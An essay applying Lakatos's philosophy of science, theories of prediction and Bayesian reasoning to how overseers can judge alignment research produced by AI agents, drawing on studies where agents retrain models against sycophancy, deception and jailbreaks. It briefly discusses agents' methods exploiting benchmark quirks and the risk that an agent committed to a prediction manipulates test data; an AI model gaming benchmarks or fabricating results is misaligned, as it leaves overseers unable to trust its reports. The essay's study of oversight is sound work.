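# Telling progressive from degenerating research when AI systems generate alignment research

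## What does it mean for research to progress or degenerate?

In the philosophy of science, a research programme is a series of theories or methods that share basic assumptions and that researchers develop over time. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, who introduced the term, called a programme progressive when its changes predict new facts and some of those predictions turn out to be true. He called it degenerating when its changes only account for known failures. His examples came mostly from physics and chemistry, but the distinction may also help with a recent problem in AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend. AI agents now carry out part of that research, and they produce more of it than people can check.

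In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with "jailbreaks" (harmful requests in disguise). The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a way to retrain the model, ran the training and studied the score before the next attempt. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and Anthropic counted more than 150 attempts in a single run on deception. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these are far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them.

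An automated alignment researcher is an agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human direction. The overseer is whoever decides whether to trust its output, pay for more of it or stop it, such as a laboratory's safety lead or a funder. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used a single published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, so the overseer has to judge a long run of variations as a whole. Checking them one at a time would not settle the decision, even if there were time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses this task of steering a body of research, which means assessing which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work covers enough ground. The paper classes it among the tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors of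 judgement. Lakatos tried to state criteria for such judgements.

Alignment researchers often measure success with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. It serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a property that nobody can measure directly, such as whether a model would deceive people once it is in wide use. Chen and colleagues expressed each result as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

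share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that moves from 0.4 to 0.7 on a scale with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. For each failure, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any one benchmark shows no gain. Hill-climbing means repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise the score. The method can come to fit the quirks of a benchmark while the underlying behaviour stays the same, so researchers add a held-out test with data that wasn't used to develop or choose the method.

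Agents that hill-climb build on whatever has scored best so far, so the score rises almost automatically. Lakatos had a stricter standard for progress, which he reached through a problem about what failed tests can show.

### Why one failed test refutes no theory

Karl Popper, in whose department Lakatos worked, argued that scientists should say in advance which observations would make them give up a theory, test it hard, and drop it when it fails. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, called the simple form of this view naive falsificationism and argued that it cannot work. Part of his case goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who pointed out in the early twentieth century that an experiment tests several theories together.

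A theory yields a prediction about something observable only with the help of auxiliary hypotheses. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) is Newtonian mechanics. The laws of motion and gravitation imply nothing about what will appear in the night sky until an astronomer adds the positions, masses and velocities of the bodies concerned. Write T for the theory, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary hypotheses and O for the predicted observation. The reasoning after a failed test then runs:

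1. If T and A₁, …, Aₙ are all true, O occurs.
2. O does not occur.
3. Therefore at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

Logic alone doesn't show which premise is false. The auxiliary hypotheses tend to include an unstated one, the *ceteris paribus* clause, the assumption that no other factor is at work. Instruments add more hypotheses. For example, a telescope reading counts as evidence only given some theory of optics.

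Lakatos's historical example is the chemist William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Jean Stas measured chlorine at about 35.5 and concluded in 1860 that the idea had no foundation. His refutation rested on the assumption that chemical purification had left him with a single pure substance. Half a century later, Ernest Rutherford's school found that this assumption was flawed because two forms of an element can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still differ in weight. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two such forms, with weights close to 35 and 37.

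Popper knew that no refutation is conclusive, so he proposed that researchers agree to treat certain background knowledge as unproblematic while they test a theory, and blame the theory if the test fails. Lakatos objected that the background knowledge has often had little testing itself, and that the way forward may be to overthrow it, as it was for Prout. He thought researchers should leave open which part is to blame, try replacing different parts in turn, and adopt the replacement that adds the most confirmed content. Because this requires comparing an earlier version with a later one, Lakatos applied the terms "progressive" and "degenerating" to a series of theories rather than to a single theory.

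### Hard core, protective belt and heuristics

A series of theories forms one programme because the theories share a hard core, the assumptions that people working in the programme do not give up when a test fails. Researchers choose to protect the core, and they may do so long before the evidence for it is strong. When something goes wrong, they change the protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses around it. Lakatos called the rule against blaming the core the negative heuristic. The positive heuristic is a partly worked-out set of hints on what to build next and how to alter the belt. In Lakatos's telling, Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed sun. He knew that this model was false and had a fair idea of how to develop it, by letting the sun move as well, adding more planets and giving the bodies size.

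In his lectures, Lakatos used an invented story to show how the parts work. A planet strays slightly from its calculated path. The Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation, suggests that a small unknown planet is pulling on the first, computes its orbit and asks for a bigger telescope. If the telescope shows nothing, the Newtonian suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, works out where the cloud must be and sends a satellite. If the satellite records no cloud, the theory behind its instruments may be wrong. Lakatos counted this sequence as an outstanding success, even though it resembles a string of excuses, because each excuse gave observers something new to look for and he supposed that some of the searches succeeded.

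### The conditions for progress

Those two features of the story correspond to the two halves of Lakatos's standard. A change is theoretically progressive if the new version has excess empirical content, meaning that it rules out observable states of affairs that the old version allowed, and so predicts something new. The new version must also account for what the old one got right, a condition Lakatos included in a longer essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). Without this condition, a change could count as theoretically progressive even if the theory gained content in one place by giving it up in another. A change is empirically progressive if observation then confirms some of the excess content. A change that falls short of Lakatos's standard is degenerating.

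Einstein's theory of gravitation met the whole standard when it replaced Newton's. It explained what Newton's theory had explained, and it ruled out light travelling in straight lines near large masses, which the physics of the day permitted. Observations during an eclipse supported Einstein's prediction that the light would bend. Galileo's view that objects on Earth naturally move in circles had no new content, in Lakatos's judgement, because it forbade nothing beyond what the theories it was meant to improve on already forbade. A 1924 theory by Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater, on how atoms and light exchange energy, had plenty of new content, but experiments refuted all its new predictions.

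The standard is looser for a programme as a whole. Each step has to add content, but confirmation need only come "intermittently", a word Lakatos chose to leave room for stubbornness. A programme can therefore degenerate by ceasing to predict anything new or by making new predictions that keep failing. Lakatos thought Marxism had done both at different times. Marxists had predicted, for example, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society, and when that failed they supplied explanations that predicted nothing further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a verdict of degeneration is provisional, since a degenerating programme can recover.

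Philosophers still disagree over whether a fact must have been unknown to count as new, or only unused in building the theory. They also distinguish several senses in which a repair can be ad hoc, meaning made only to save a theory from a failed test.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Nineteenth-century astronomers twice tried the repair that Lakatos imagined. By the 1840s Uranus had drifted measurably from the path that Newton's theory gave it, even after astronomers accounted for the pull of the other known planets. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England, working independently, kept the theory and dropped the assumption that the list of planets was complete. Each used the deviations to calculate the position of an unseen planet. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, searched the region that Le Verrier had named and found Neptune within about one degree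 of the predicted place. Both calculations had put the planet much too far from the Sun, but the main claim of the new auxiliary hypothesis, that there was a large planet in that part of the sky, was new and true.

Le Verrier then tried the same approach on Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that it moved about 38 arcseconds per century further than the known planets could explain (the modern figure is 43, and an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). He proposed a planet, or a group of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. That same year an amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, claimed to have watched a dark spot cross the Sun, and the supposed planet was soon named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, both against the Sun's disc and during total eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting.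 In November 1915 Einstein derived the unexplained 43 arcseconds from general relativity, without an extra body.

The Neptune and Vulcan repairs looked the same when they were proposed. Each left the hard core intact and added an unseen mass to the protective belt, and Le Verrier had a hand in both. Each was also theoretically progressive, since it named a body that observers could find or fail to find. Observers found only Neptune, so only that repair was empirically progressive. An overseer cannot tell which of the two a proposed repair resembles by studying its form, however closely, until someone runs the independent test.

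Vulcan's absence did not immediately make Newtonian astronomy a degenerating programme, and Lakatos thought astronomers were right to stay with it. In his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave, he used Mercury to show that a verdict against Newton would have required astronomers to accept first that their data on the planets were sound and then that no further influence was at work. The second decision was very risky. The anomaly became strong evidence against Newton only when a better theory explained it, 56 years after Le Verrier's report. That precedent is difficult to apply for an overseer whose agents finish a run in two days.

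### An alignment programme in Lakatos's terms

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) contains a repair of the same kind. In the study, automated alignment researchers looked for ways to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. This set-up imitates a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The paper does not use Lakatos's vocabulary, so applying it here is a matter of interpretation.

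The hard core can reasonably be read as the assumption that the strong model already has abilities that a weak teacher's faulty labels can draw out. The protective belt contains the choices about how to draw them out: how to extract the strong model's own predictions, how much weight to give a doubtful label, and which examples to train on. Most of the agents' variations change these choices. One of their methods estimates when the weak teacher is likely to err, combines that estimate with the strong model's own predictions, and corrects the labels before training. Several others also search the strong model's internal signals for evidence that a label is reliable, and this shared approach comes close to a positive heuristic.

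After the label-correcting method did well in the original experiments, Wen and colleagues tried it on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. The gain on a held-out evaluation was half a point, which was within noise. They traced the problem to the model's preferences between pairs of answers, which were too weak to correct any labels, and suspected "an elicitation failure on our part rather than a fundamental limitation". They had elicited those preferences only as a forced choice in a single token, and they named untried alternatives, such as letting the model reason before it chooses. In Lakatos's terms, they attributed the failure to an auxiliary assumption in the protective belt, about how to elicit preferences, and kept the core of the programme.

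Le Verrier did the same both times, so the move by itself counts neither for the programme nor against it. If a richer way of asking produces a gain on the same production data and nothing else follows from the change, the programme has only accounted for a known failure. It would be theoretically progressive if the researchers also committed themselves to a wider claim, for instance that the method will work on any new dataset where the model's own preferences are strong and fail wherever they are weak. An earlier result hints at this pattern, since another of the agents' ideas carried over from chat data to mathematics but failed on computer code, where the strong model's unaided predictions were much poorer. Wen and colleagues also give a diagnosis that protects the programme less, that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models on which the agents found them.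 The two diagnoses lead to different expectations about the next dataset, so a test could separate them.

### Has anyone applied the criteria to automated alignment research?

As of December 2026, no published work appears to score automated alignment research by Lakatos's criteria. Any verdict of "progressive" or "degenerating" on such research must therefore be inferred from experiments designed to answer other questions.

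The closest writing on AI uses Lakatos's terms for different purposes. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) applies them to AI systems that revise their own models of the world, with the architecture as hard core and the learned parameters as protective belt. Most training adjusts only the belt, but the most advanced systems in the scheme would reorganise the core when errors persist. For Lakatos, that would amount to leaving one programme for another. The paper does include a requirement close to his, that a revision should measurably improve results on held-out probes or in experiments and not merely fit past errors. *The Denario project* (2025), a report on AI agents for scientific research, discusses whether such agents merely assist existing programmes or change the nature of scientific knowledge. One worry it raises is that language models produce novel predictions in forms that people cannot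 always interpret or falsify.

Full assessments exist in other fields. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) evaluates the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain and emphasizes how the field develops over time. It describes repeated corroboration of very similar ideas as one symptom of degeneration, and an overseer could look for this directly. The symptom deserves attention here because 98% of the sycophancy methods came from one technique, although a run of similar methods could still be progressive if each led to a new prediction that proved correct.

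In *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, Kitajima (2025) used Lakatos's criteria to compare two responses to a puzzle in quantum physics. One, superdeterminism, holds that the settings of measuring devices are correlated with hidden properties of the particles they measure. Its existing models are speculative, and some of the physicists who built them acknowledge that the models yield no new predictions. Kitajima judged the rival position to be ahead for now, but did not recommend abandoning superdeterminism. He proposed changing its positive heuristic so that its supporters would study partial correlations, whose strength they can quantify.

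## When does a correct prediction count in a programme's favour?

Lakatos required a progressive programme to predict new facts, but his followers soon disagreed about what makes a fact new. Einstein's derivation of the unexplained 43 arcseconds in Mercury's motion is one of the best-known successes of general relativity, yet astronomers had known about the anomaly for decades. If a fact must be unknown to count as new, the derivation did not count in favour of Einstein's programme. An overseer faces the same problem when an AI agent proposes an explanation that fits the results of experiments it has already run.

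### Three accounts of novelty

Lakatos at first followed Popper in using a temporal test, which counts a fact as new if nobody knew it when the theory was proposed. The bending of starlight passes because nobody had measured it before the eclipse of 1919, while Mercury's motion fails because Le Verrier had published it before Einstein proposed his theory. Dated records usually make the test easy to apply, but it makes the strength of evidence depend on the order in which people happened to work. If Einstein had published before Le Verrier, Mercury's motion would have counted as new, even with the same equations and observations. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, calls that consequence absurd and notes that philosophers abandoned the temporal account long ago.

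Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed a heuristic account in 1973, on which a fact is new if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it. Philosophers call such evidence use-novel. For example, Zahar held that Einstein had not used Mercury's known behaviour to construct general relativity, so deriving that behaviour from the theory counted fully in its favour.

Zahar's formal definition was slightly different, requiring that the fact play no part in the problem the theorist set out to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) credits the philosopher Michael Gardner with separating the two ideas, and Mercury shows why the distinction matters. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's motion from an earlier version of general relativity and got about 18 arcseconds instead of the observed 43. Einstein later listed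 this shortfall among his reasons for giving that version up. Mercury was therefore part of the problem and helped to eliminate a candidate, even though Einstein never wrote the observed figure into the final equations. Similarly, when AI agents discard every method with a poor score, the score shapes the method that survives.

The heuristic account also requires information that assessors often lack. Published papers rarely record what a theorist knew and intended, and Douglas and Magnus point out in *State of the field* that use-novelty is harder to establish than a date. Many philosophers also object on principle, because they find it strange that the support for a theory should depend on its inventor's biography.

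John Worrall, who had helped Zahar develop the account, later kept most of it but removed its reliance on the theorist's biography. He asks whether anyone would *need* the fact to arrive at the theory. Many theories have a core that leaves some quantities open, and scientists use data to fix them. For example, the wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, but a physicist can calculate it from the bright and dark fringes the light makes after passing through two slits. The completed theory then fits those fringes, but the fit supports it only if there is separate reason to think that light is a wave. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that result supports both the completed theory and its core.

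Mercury does well on Worrall's test. General relativity gives the extra movement of the perihelion in each orbit as

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit's long axis, and e a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle. Physicists and astronomers had measured all of these by other means, so nobody needed the anomaly to set any of them. Vulcan's supporters did need it, to choose the hidden planet's mass and distance.

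In 1974 Alan Musgrave offered a third account, the theoretical account, on which a fact is new for a theory if the best rival theory does not predict it. Mercury's 43 arcseconds count because they were not a straightforward consequence of Newtonian mechanics, although a Newtonian could always obtain the figure by adding the right unseen mass. Barnes thinks this account makes the value of new facts trivial, because evidence obviously favours a theory more when nothing else explains it. Another problem is that a fact stops being new when somebody thinks of a rival that predicts it, although neither the theory nor the fact has changed. Musgrave was still right that the alternatives matter, and they appear below as a term in Bayes' rule.

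The heuristic account comes closest to existing practice in automated alignment research, because researchers use held-out tests to try to obtain use-novel evidence. The test data can be years old, as long as the underlying model's training data did not include the test items.

### Why a prediction might be worth more than a fit

Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory was built or adjusted to accommodate it. Popper and Lakatos held an extreme version, in which accommodated evidence gives no support. Ronald Giere later defended that version by arguing that facts used in building a model "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis".

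Colin Howson gave a simple counterexample. Suppose an urn contains black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ticket 1,000 times, replacing it each time, gets black on 600 draws, and concludes that about 60% of the tickets are black. The conclusion comes entirely from the data, and the data support it very well. Howson thought Giere had confused the experiment with its result. The result could not refute a hypothesis built to fit it, but the experiment could easily have given a different result. Predictivists now largely accept that accommodation provides some support, and claim only that prediction provides more.

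Patrick Maher's 1988 thought experiment is the best-known argument for that weaker claim. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, which give an irregular sequence of heads and tails, and then states a theory that the first 100 tosses are those 99 results followed by heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both people now hold the same theory, and the same 99 results agree with it, but most of us would trust the person who predicted them much more about the hundredth toss.

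Maher argues that the successful predictions are evidence of a reliable method. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Even someone who had put the chance of a reliable method at one in a billion should now think a reliable method far more likely than luck. The accommodator would have matched the 99 results whatever they were, so the match is no evidence of any ability to predict. The chance of heads on the next toss therefore stays at one half.

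Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 results strictly alternate between heads and tails. If both people then forecast that the pattern will continue, the difference between them almost disappears. Lange concluded that prediction mattered in Maher's version because the irregular sequence looked like an arbitrary list, in which the truth of one item is no evidence about the next. The predictor's success suggested that the items were connected. When anyone can see the pattern, it matters little whether the forecast came before or after the results. Similarly, an overseer who understands why an alignment method should work may need its record of forecasts less than one who sees only a list of training settings.

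Hitchcock and Sober argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that the danger of accommodation is overfitting. Real data contain noise, so a theory that fits them too closely also fits the noise and will do worse on new data. In their example, Penny forms a theory from part of a dataset and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before she forms hers. If we know nothing else about the two theories, Penny's success is a reason to think that she did not overfit, and we have no such reason in Annie's case.

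Sometimes we do know more. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate the predictive accuracy of a family of curves from its fit and its complexity:

score = log P(data | best-fitting curve in the family) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose the best straight line, with two parameters, has a log-probability of −30, and the best curve from a family with ten parameters has −25. Their scores are −32 and −35, so the line should predict better even though it fits worse. If Penny's and Annie's theories both have such scores, Hitchcock and Sober see no further reason to ask who predicted what. They object to accommodation only when the method does not guard against overfitting.

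Douglas and Magnus doubt that a formula can generally replace prediction. Akaike's result depends on assumptions that may fail, and it applies to fitting curves to data, which is very different from judging a theory with wide scope. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a model, such as a neural network, fits noisy training data exactly and still does well on new data. This is puzzling for anyone who expects simpler models to generalise better. Counting such a model's parameters is a doubtful guide to how well it will generalise, but testing it on unused data is still informative. Overseers therefore have a practical reason to want predictions, since most alignment methods involve networks whose complexity nobody knows how to measure well.

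### The case for ignoring history

John Stuart Mill took the opposing view in 1843. He wrote that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and he found it strange that scientific thinkers should care about them. John Maynard Keynes gave a fuller argument in 1921. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, such as an established theory that suggests it. That reason gives the hypothesis support beyond the data, which a hypothesis invented only to fit the data lacks. On this view, a lucky guess gains no extra support from having been made before the data were seen.

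Howson turned this into an argument about probabilities. Two frameworks might each have a prior probability of 0.2. One entails the observed result. The other has a free parameter with ten equally likely values, only one of which gives the result. After the experiment, supporters of the flexible framework pick that value. The resulting theory had a prior probability of 0.02, a tenth of the framework's. Both theories now entail the result, but the one that predicted it remains ten times as probable. Howson's explanation of this difference depends on the content of the theories, not on timing or motives.

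Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, adds two objections to predictivism. First, it appears to reward ignorance, since a theorist who avoids looking at the evidence can get more credit for the same theory than one who uses all of it. Second, when many theorists compete for a long time, some will make a striking prediction by luck. This problem gets worse when an AI system can try thousands of options. Syrjänen would judge a theory by what it implies about the world, including how specific its predictions are and how wide a range of cases they cover.

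These arguments count against strong predictivism, the view that prediction has value of its own. They count much less against weak predictivism, the view that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as a reliable method or a theory that does not overfit. Maher argues for the weak version, as do Hitchcock and Sober. Keynes's argument even supports it in a way, because someone who makes a confident prediction probably has a reason for it, and an outsider can learn that the reason exists without knowing what it is.

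The disagreement is therefore largely about how much the assessor knows. Someone who fully understood a theory, its rivals and the evidence might have little use for the theory's history. Douglas and Magnus reply that no working scientist understands them that completely. Scientists can also misjudge their own work. Peter Lipton suggested that a scientist trying to accommodate an awkward result may force it into the theory and sincerely believe it belongs there. Colleagues who know the scientist accommodated the result then have a reason to check more carefully.

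Fitting a hypothesis to existing data can also have an advantage over predicting new data. Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that a researcher who has committed to a prediction has a motive to manipulate or fabricate the data, whereas data that came before the hypothesis are less open to this suspicion. An overseer could address this concern by having someone else collect the data, so that the agent that made the prediction has no control over the test.

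### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo judged evidence by how demanding the test was rather than by when the evidence arrived. A severe test is one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. Prediction and severity often go together, but Mayo showed that either can occur without the other.

Suppose a teacher calculates from a class's exam scores that the average is 1,120. The teacher built this hypothesis from the data, and any set of scores would have produced a figure that fitted them. Giere held that because a fit was guaranteed, the data gave the hypothesis no support. Mayo answers that the calculation was guaranteed to produce some figure that fitted, but not 1,120 in particular. If the average were not 1,120, the hypothesis would not fit the scores, so it has passed a test as severe as any test can be, although it predicted nothing.

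Her example of a bad accommodation is a study of infant care. Researchers compared many early experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, and found several strong correlations. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to turn up by chance even if no experience had any effect. A hypothesis based on the strongest one has therefore not passed a severe test.

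On the severity account, the history of a hypothesis matters when it changes the probability that the procedure would have produced a success even if the hypothesis were false. Averaging the scores in one class is very unlikely to produce a false success, but searching through hundreds of correlations can easily produce one. Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo applies different definitions of severity to these two examples. Mayo acknowledges two versions but maintains that they express a single idea.

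Mayo also applies it to the 1919 eclipse. Expeditions to Brazil and Príncipe produced two sets of results that agreed with Einstein's prediction, but a third set, from Brazil, did not. The physicists rejected the third set, saying that the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror in the instrument. They came up with this explanation after seeing the unwelcome result, which looks suspicious. Mayo thinks it was still legitimate, because evidence about the mirror tested the explanation severely. Robert Hudson disputes the history and argues that there were good reasons to doubt the explanation at the time. Both treat the state of the mirror as the question to settle, and a researcher could examine that without assuming anything about Einstein's theory.

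### The calculation with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence E should change one's confidence in a theory T:

P(T|E) = P(E|T) × P(T) / [P(E|T) × P(T) + P(E|not-T) × P(not-T)]

P(T) is the prior, the degree of belief in T before seeing the evidence. P(E|T) is the probability of the evidence if T is true, and P(E|not-T) is its probability if T is false. The result, P(T|E), is the posterior, the degree of belief one should have in T after seeing the evidence. Worrall explains in *Philosophy of Science* that, on this approach, evidence confirms a theory if and only if it raises the theory's probability.

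Let T be the claim that a new training method really makes a model less sycophantic, and suppose that the overseer starts with a prior of 0.2. If T is true, there is a 0.9 chance of a large improvement on a given test. The agents first report an improvement on the benchmark that they used to develop the method. They would probably have found one even if the method only exploited quirks of the benchmark, so let P(E|not-T) be 0.8:

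0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22

The report hardly changes anything. Now suppose that the improvement appears on a held-out test of a very different kind, where a method that merely exploited the benchmark would have only a 0.1 chance of success:

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The prior and P(E|T) are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how unlikely the result would be if the theory were false. Predicting a result in advance does not by itself make it unlikely. An agent might correctly forecast that the next variation on a familiar method will do about as well as the last one, but if almost anyone would have expected that, the overseer's probability for the theory is again close to 0.22.

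The term P(E|not-T) also accounts for what was right in Musgrave's proposal, because "not-T" covers every rival explanation. Suppose half of the probability outside T belongs to one rival that gives the held-out result a 0.9 chance, and the other half to alternatives that give it a 0.1 chance. P(E|not-T) is then 0.5, and the posterior falls from 0.69 to 0.31. Overlooking a rival that also predicts the result can therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is.

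The same calculation can test the wider claim that the success of Wen and colleagues' label-correcting method depends on how clear the strong model's own preferences are. In a hypothetical test on six new datasets, three with clear preferences and three with weak ones, the method succeeds on exactly the three with clear preferences. If the strength of the preferences had nothing to do with success, three successes would fall on exactly those datasets one time in 20. With the same prior of 0.2 and P(E|T) of 0.9, the posterior is about 0.82, and the correctly predicted failures can count for as much as the correctly predicted successes.

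Taken literally, Bayes' rule also implies that Mercury's 43 arcseconds did not support general relativity. If everyone is already certain of E, then P(E) is 1, and the rule leaves the probability of T unchanged. This is the problem of old evidence. Howson's answer is to use the probabilities a person would have if they did not know E. That gives the sensible result for Mercury, but it requires estimating what someone would believe in a situation that never occurred, and philosophers still disagree about how to do that.

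### Meehl's attempt to measure risk

The psychologist Paul Meehl wanted a measure of risky prediction that did without such estimates. He thought his own field was full of predictions that could hardly fail. In large samples, almost every psychological variable correlates with almost every other, a pattern he called the crud factor. When thousands of people answered a 550-item personality questionnaire, men and women differed significantly on all but 43 items. A theory that predicts only the direction of a difference therefore has about an even chance of success, however poor it is. That makes P(E|not-T) about 0.5, as in the example with the strong rival.

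In notes for a talk, Meehl (2003) urged psychologists to find theories strong enough to predict a specific value or a narrow range. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a set of reading notes on Meehl's 1990 paper of that name, repeats his comparison with weather forecasts. Nobody is impressed by a theory that correctly predicts rain sometime in April, but people would take notice if it correctly predicted which five days it would rain, and even more if it predicted the amount for each day. Meehl thought that a theory earns credit through successes like these, and that scientists should defend it against a failed test only if it has earned that credit. He was adapting Lakatos's account, from which he took the idea of a protective belt.

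Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, sets out the index that Meehl proposed in 1990:

corroboration = closeness × intolerance

closeness = 1 − (deviation / range of plausible values)

intolerance = 1 − (width of the predicted interval / range of plausible values)

The deviation is the distance from the observed value to the nearest edge of the predicted interval, or zero if the value falls inside. Meehl called the range of plausible values the *Spielraum*, German for "room to move".

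In an example from the reading notes, a quantity can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. One theory predicts a value above 0, another predicts a value between 0.1 and 0.3, and the observed value is 0.4.

| Prediction | Closeness | Intolerance | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 1 − 0/2 = 1 | 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 1 − 0.1/2 = 0.95 | 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.9 | 0.855 |

The narrow prediction scores much higher than the vague one, even though it was wrong and the vague one was right. Meehl intended this, because he thought a near miss by a precise theory is often more impressive than a success that half of all possible results would have produced. For a series of experiments, he proposed reporting the average score and the number of experiments.

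The index can reward precision too much. If the observed value had been −0.5, the narrow prediction would have missed by 0.6 and had the wrong sign, but would still have scored 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, more than any successful prediction of "above 0" could get. Simulations point to the same weakness. Hogarty (2000), in *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences*, found that a prediction's precision affected the score far more than its accuracy did. In a dissertation on the index, *Risky Predictions, Damn Strange Coincidences, and Theory Appraisal*, Hogarty also found that a theory's closeness to the truth did not strongly affect the average score.

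A prediction's intolerance also depends on the range it is measured against. Suppose the agents predict that a new method will close between 0.5 and 0.7 of the gap to a perfect score. Measured against every value from 0 to 1, the prediction's intolerance is 0.8. But if nearly all earlier methods of the same kind closed between 0.5 and 0.7 of the gap, the plausible range is no wider than the prediction, and the intolerance is zero. An overseer should therefore set the range from the results of ordinary methods before the agents make their predictions.

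The formula also has no term for use-novelty. Someone who sees a result of 0.4 and then "predicts" a value between 0.39 and 0.41 gets a score of 0.99. The index measures risk only if the prediction came first, or at least if nobody used the result to make it. In *Predicted as observed?*, Witte, Stanciu and Zenker build that condition into their later measure of how similar a predicted effect is to an observed one, by requiring a theory to entail a specific value before anyone makes the observations.

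Meehl accepted ordinary significance tests, without requiring risky predictions, where the only question is whether a technique works, as with a fertiliser or a drug. Some alignment research is like that. An overseer can find out whether a method reduces sycophancy in one model by comparing it with a control on unused data, without considering the theory behind it. But expecting the method to work on a later, more capable model means relying on that theory, which a comparison on the present model does little to test.

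## When is a repair to a theory ad hoc?

When a theory fails a test, its supporters can nearly always find a change that removes the conflict. Critics usually call a change that does nothing else *ad hoc*, Latin for "for this". Molière mocked doctors who said opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive virtue". Lakatos mentions the joke to show that people distrusted such explanations long before philosophers tried to define what was wrong with them.

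Popper held that scientists may save a theory with a new hypothesis only if that hypothesis is independently testable, meaning that it has some observable consequence besides the result that prompted it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes this as a requirement to aim at new, falsifiable predictions. The Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses both met it.

One example of an ad hoc repair comes from the defense of phlogiston theory. Chemists once held that burning substances release an element called phlogiston. When experiments showed that some substances gain weight as they burn, some defenders of the theory replied that phlogiston has negative weight. Syrjänen treats this as a loss of specificity, because no weighing could then count against the theory. He adds that the reply could have been reasonable if the science of the day had accepted negative weights and had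 a way to test for them. Whether a repair is ad hoc can therefore depend on the accepted science and the tests available at the time.

Some philosophers have called a hypothesis ad hoc if a scientist adopts it only to rescue a favourite theory. Scott (2011) disputes this in *Moving Too Fast* with the example of two scientists, Kevin and Brian, who devise the same hypothesis from the same evidence. Kevin sees that it will predict further phenomena, while Brian knows that the President likes the old theory and will fund anyone who saves it. Scott argues that a rule for revising theories must give the same result in both cases. On this view, an overseer can judge an AI agent's repair without first working out what the agent was trying to achieve.

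### Lakatos's three grades

Lakatos used "ad hoc" for three different faults and numbered them.

| Grade | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc₁ | The repair predicts nothing new | Redefining a term so that a counterexample no longer counts |
| Ad hoc₂ | The repair predicts something new, but no test has confirmed any of it | The Lorentz-FitzGerald contraction |
| Ad hoc₃ | The repair may predict new facts successfully, but it does not come from the programme's own ideas | Planck's first radiation formula |

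An overseer can check for the first fault by comparing what the old and new versions rule out. Checking for the second takes an experiment. Lakatos described this second fault in two slightly different ways, either as new predictions that have failed or as new predictions that have not been confirmed. Under the latter description, every repair would be ad hoc₂ on the day someone proposes it. Anyone using the label should specify which meaning they intend, because an untested repair may deserve an experiment that a refuted one does not.

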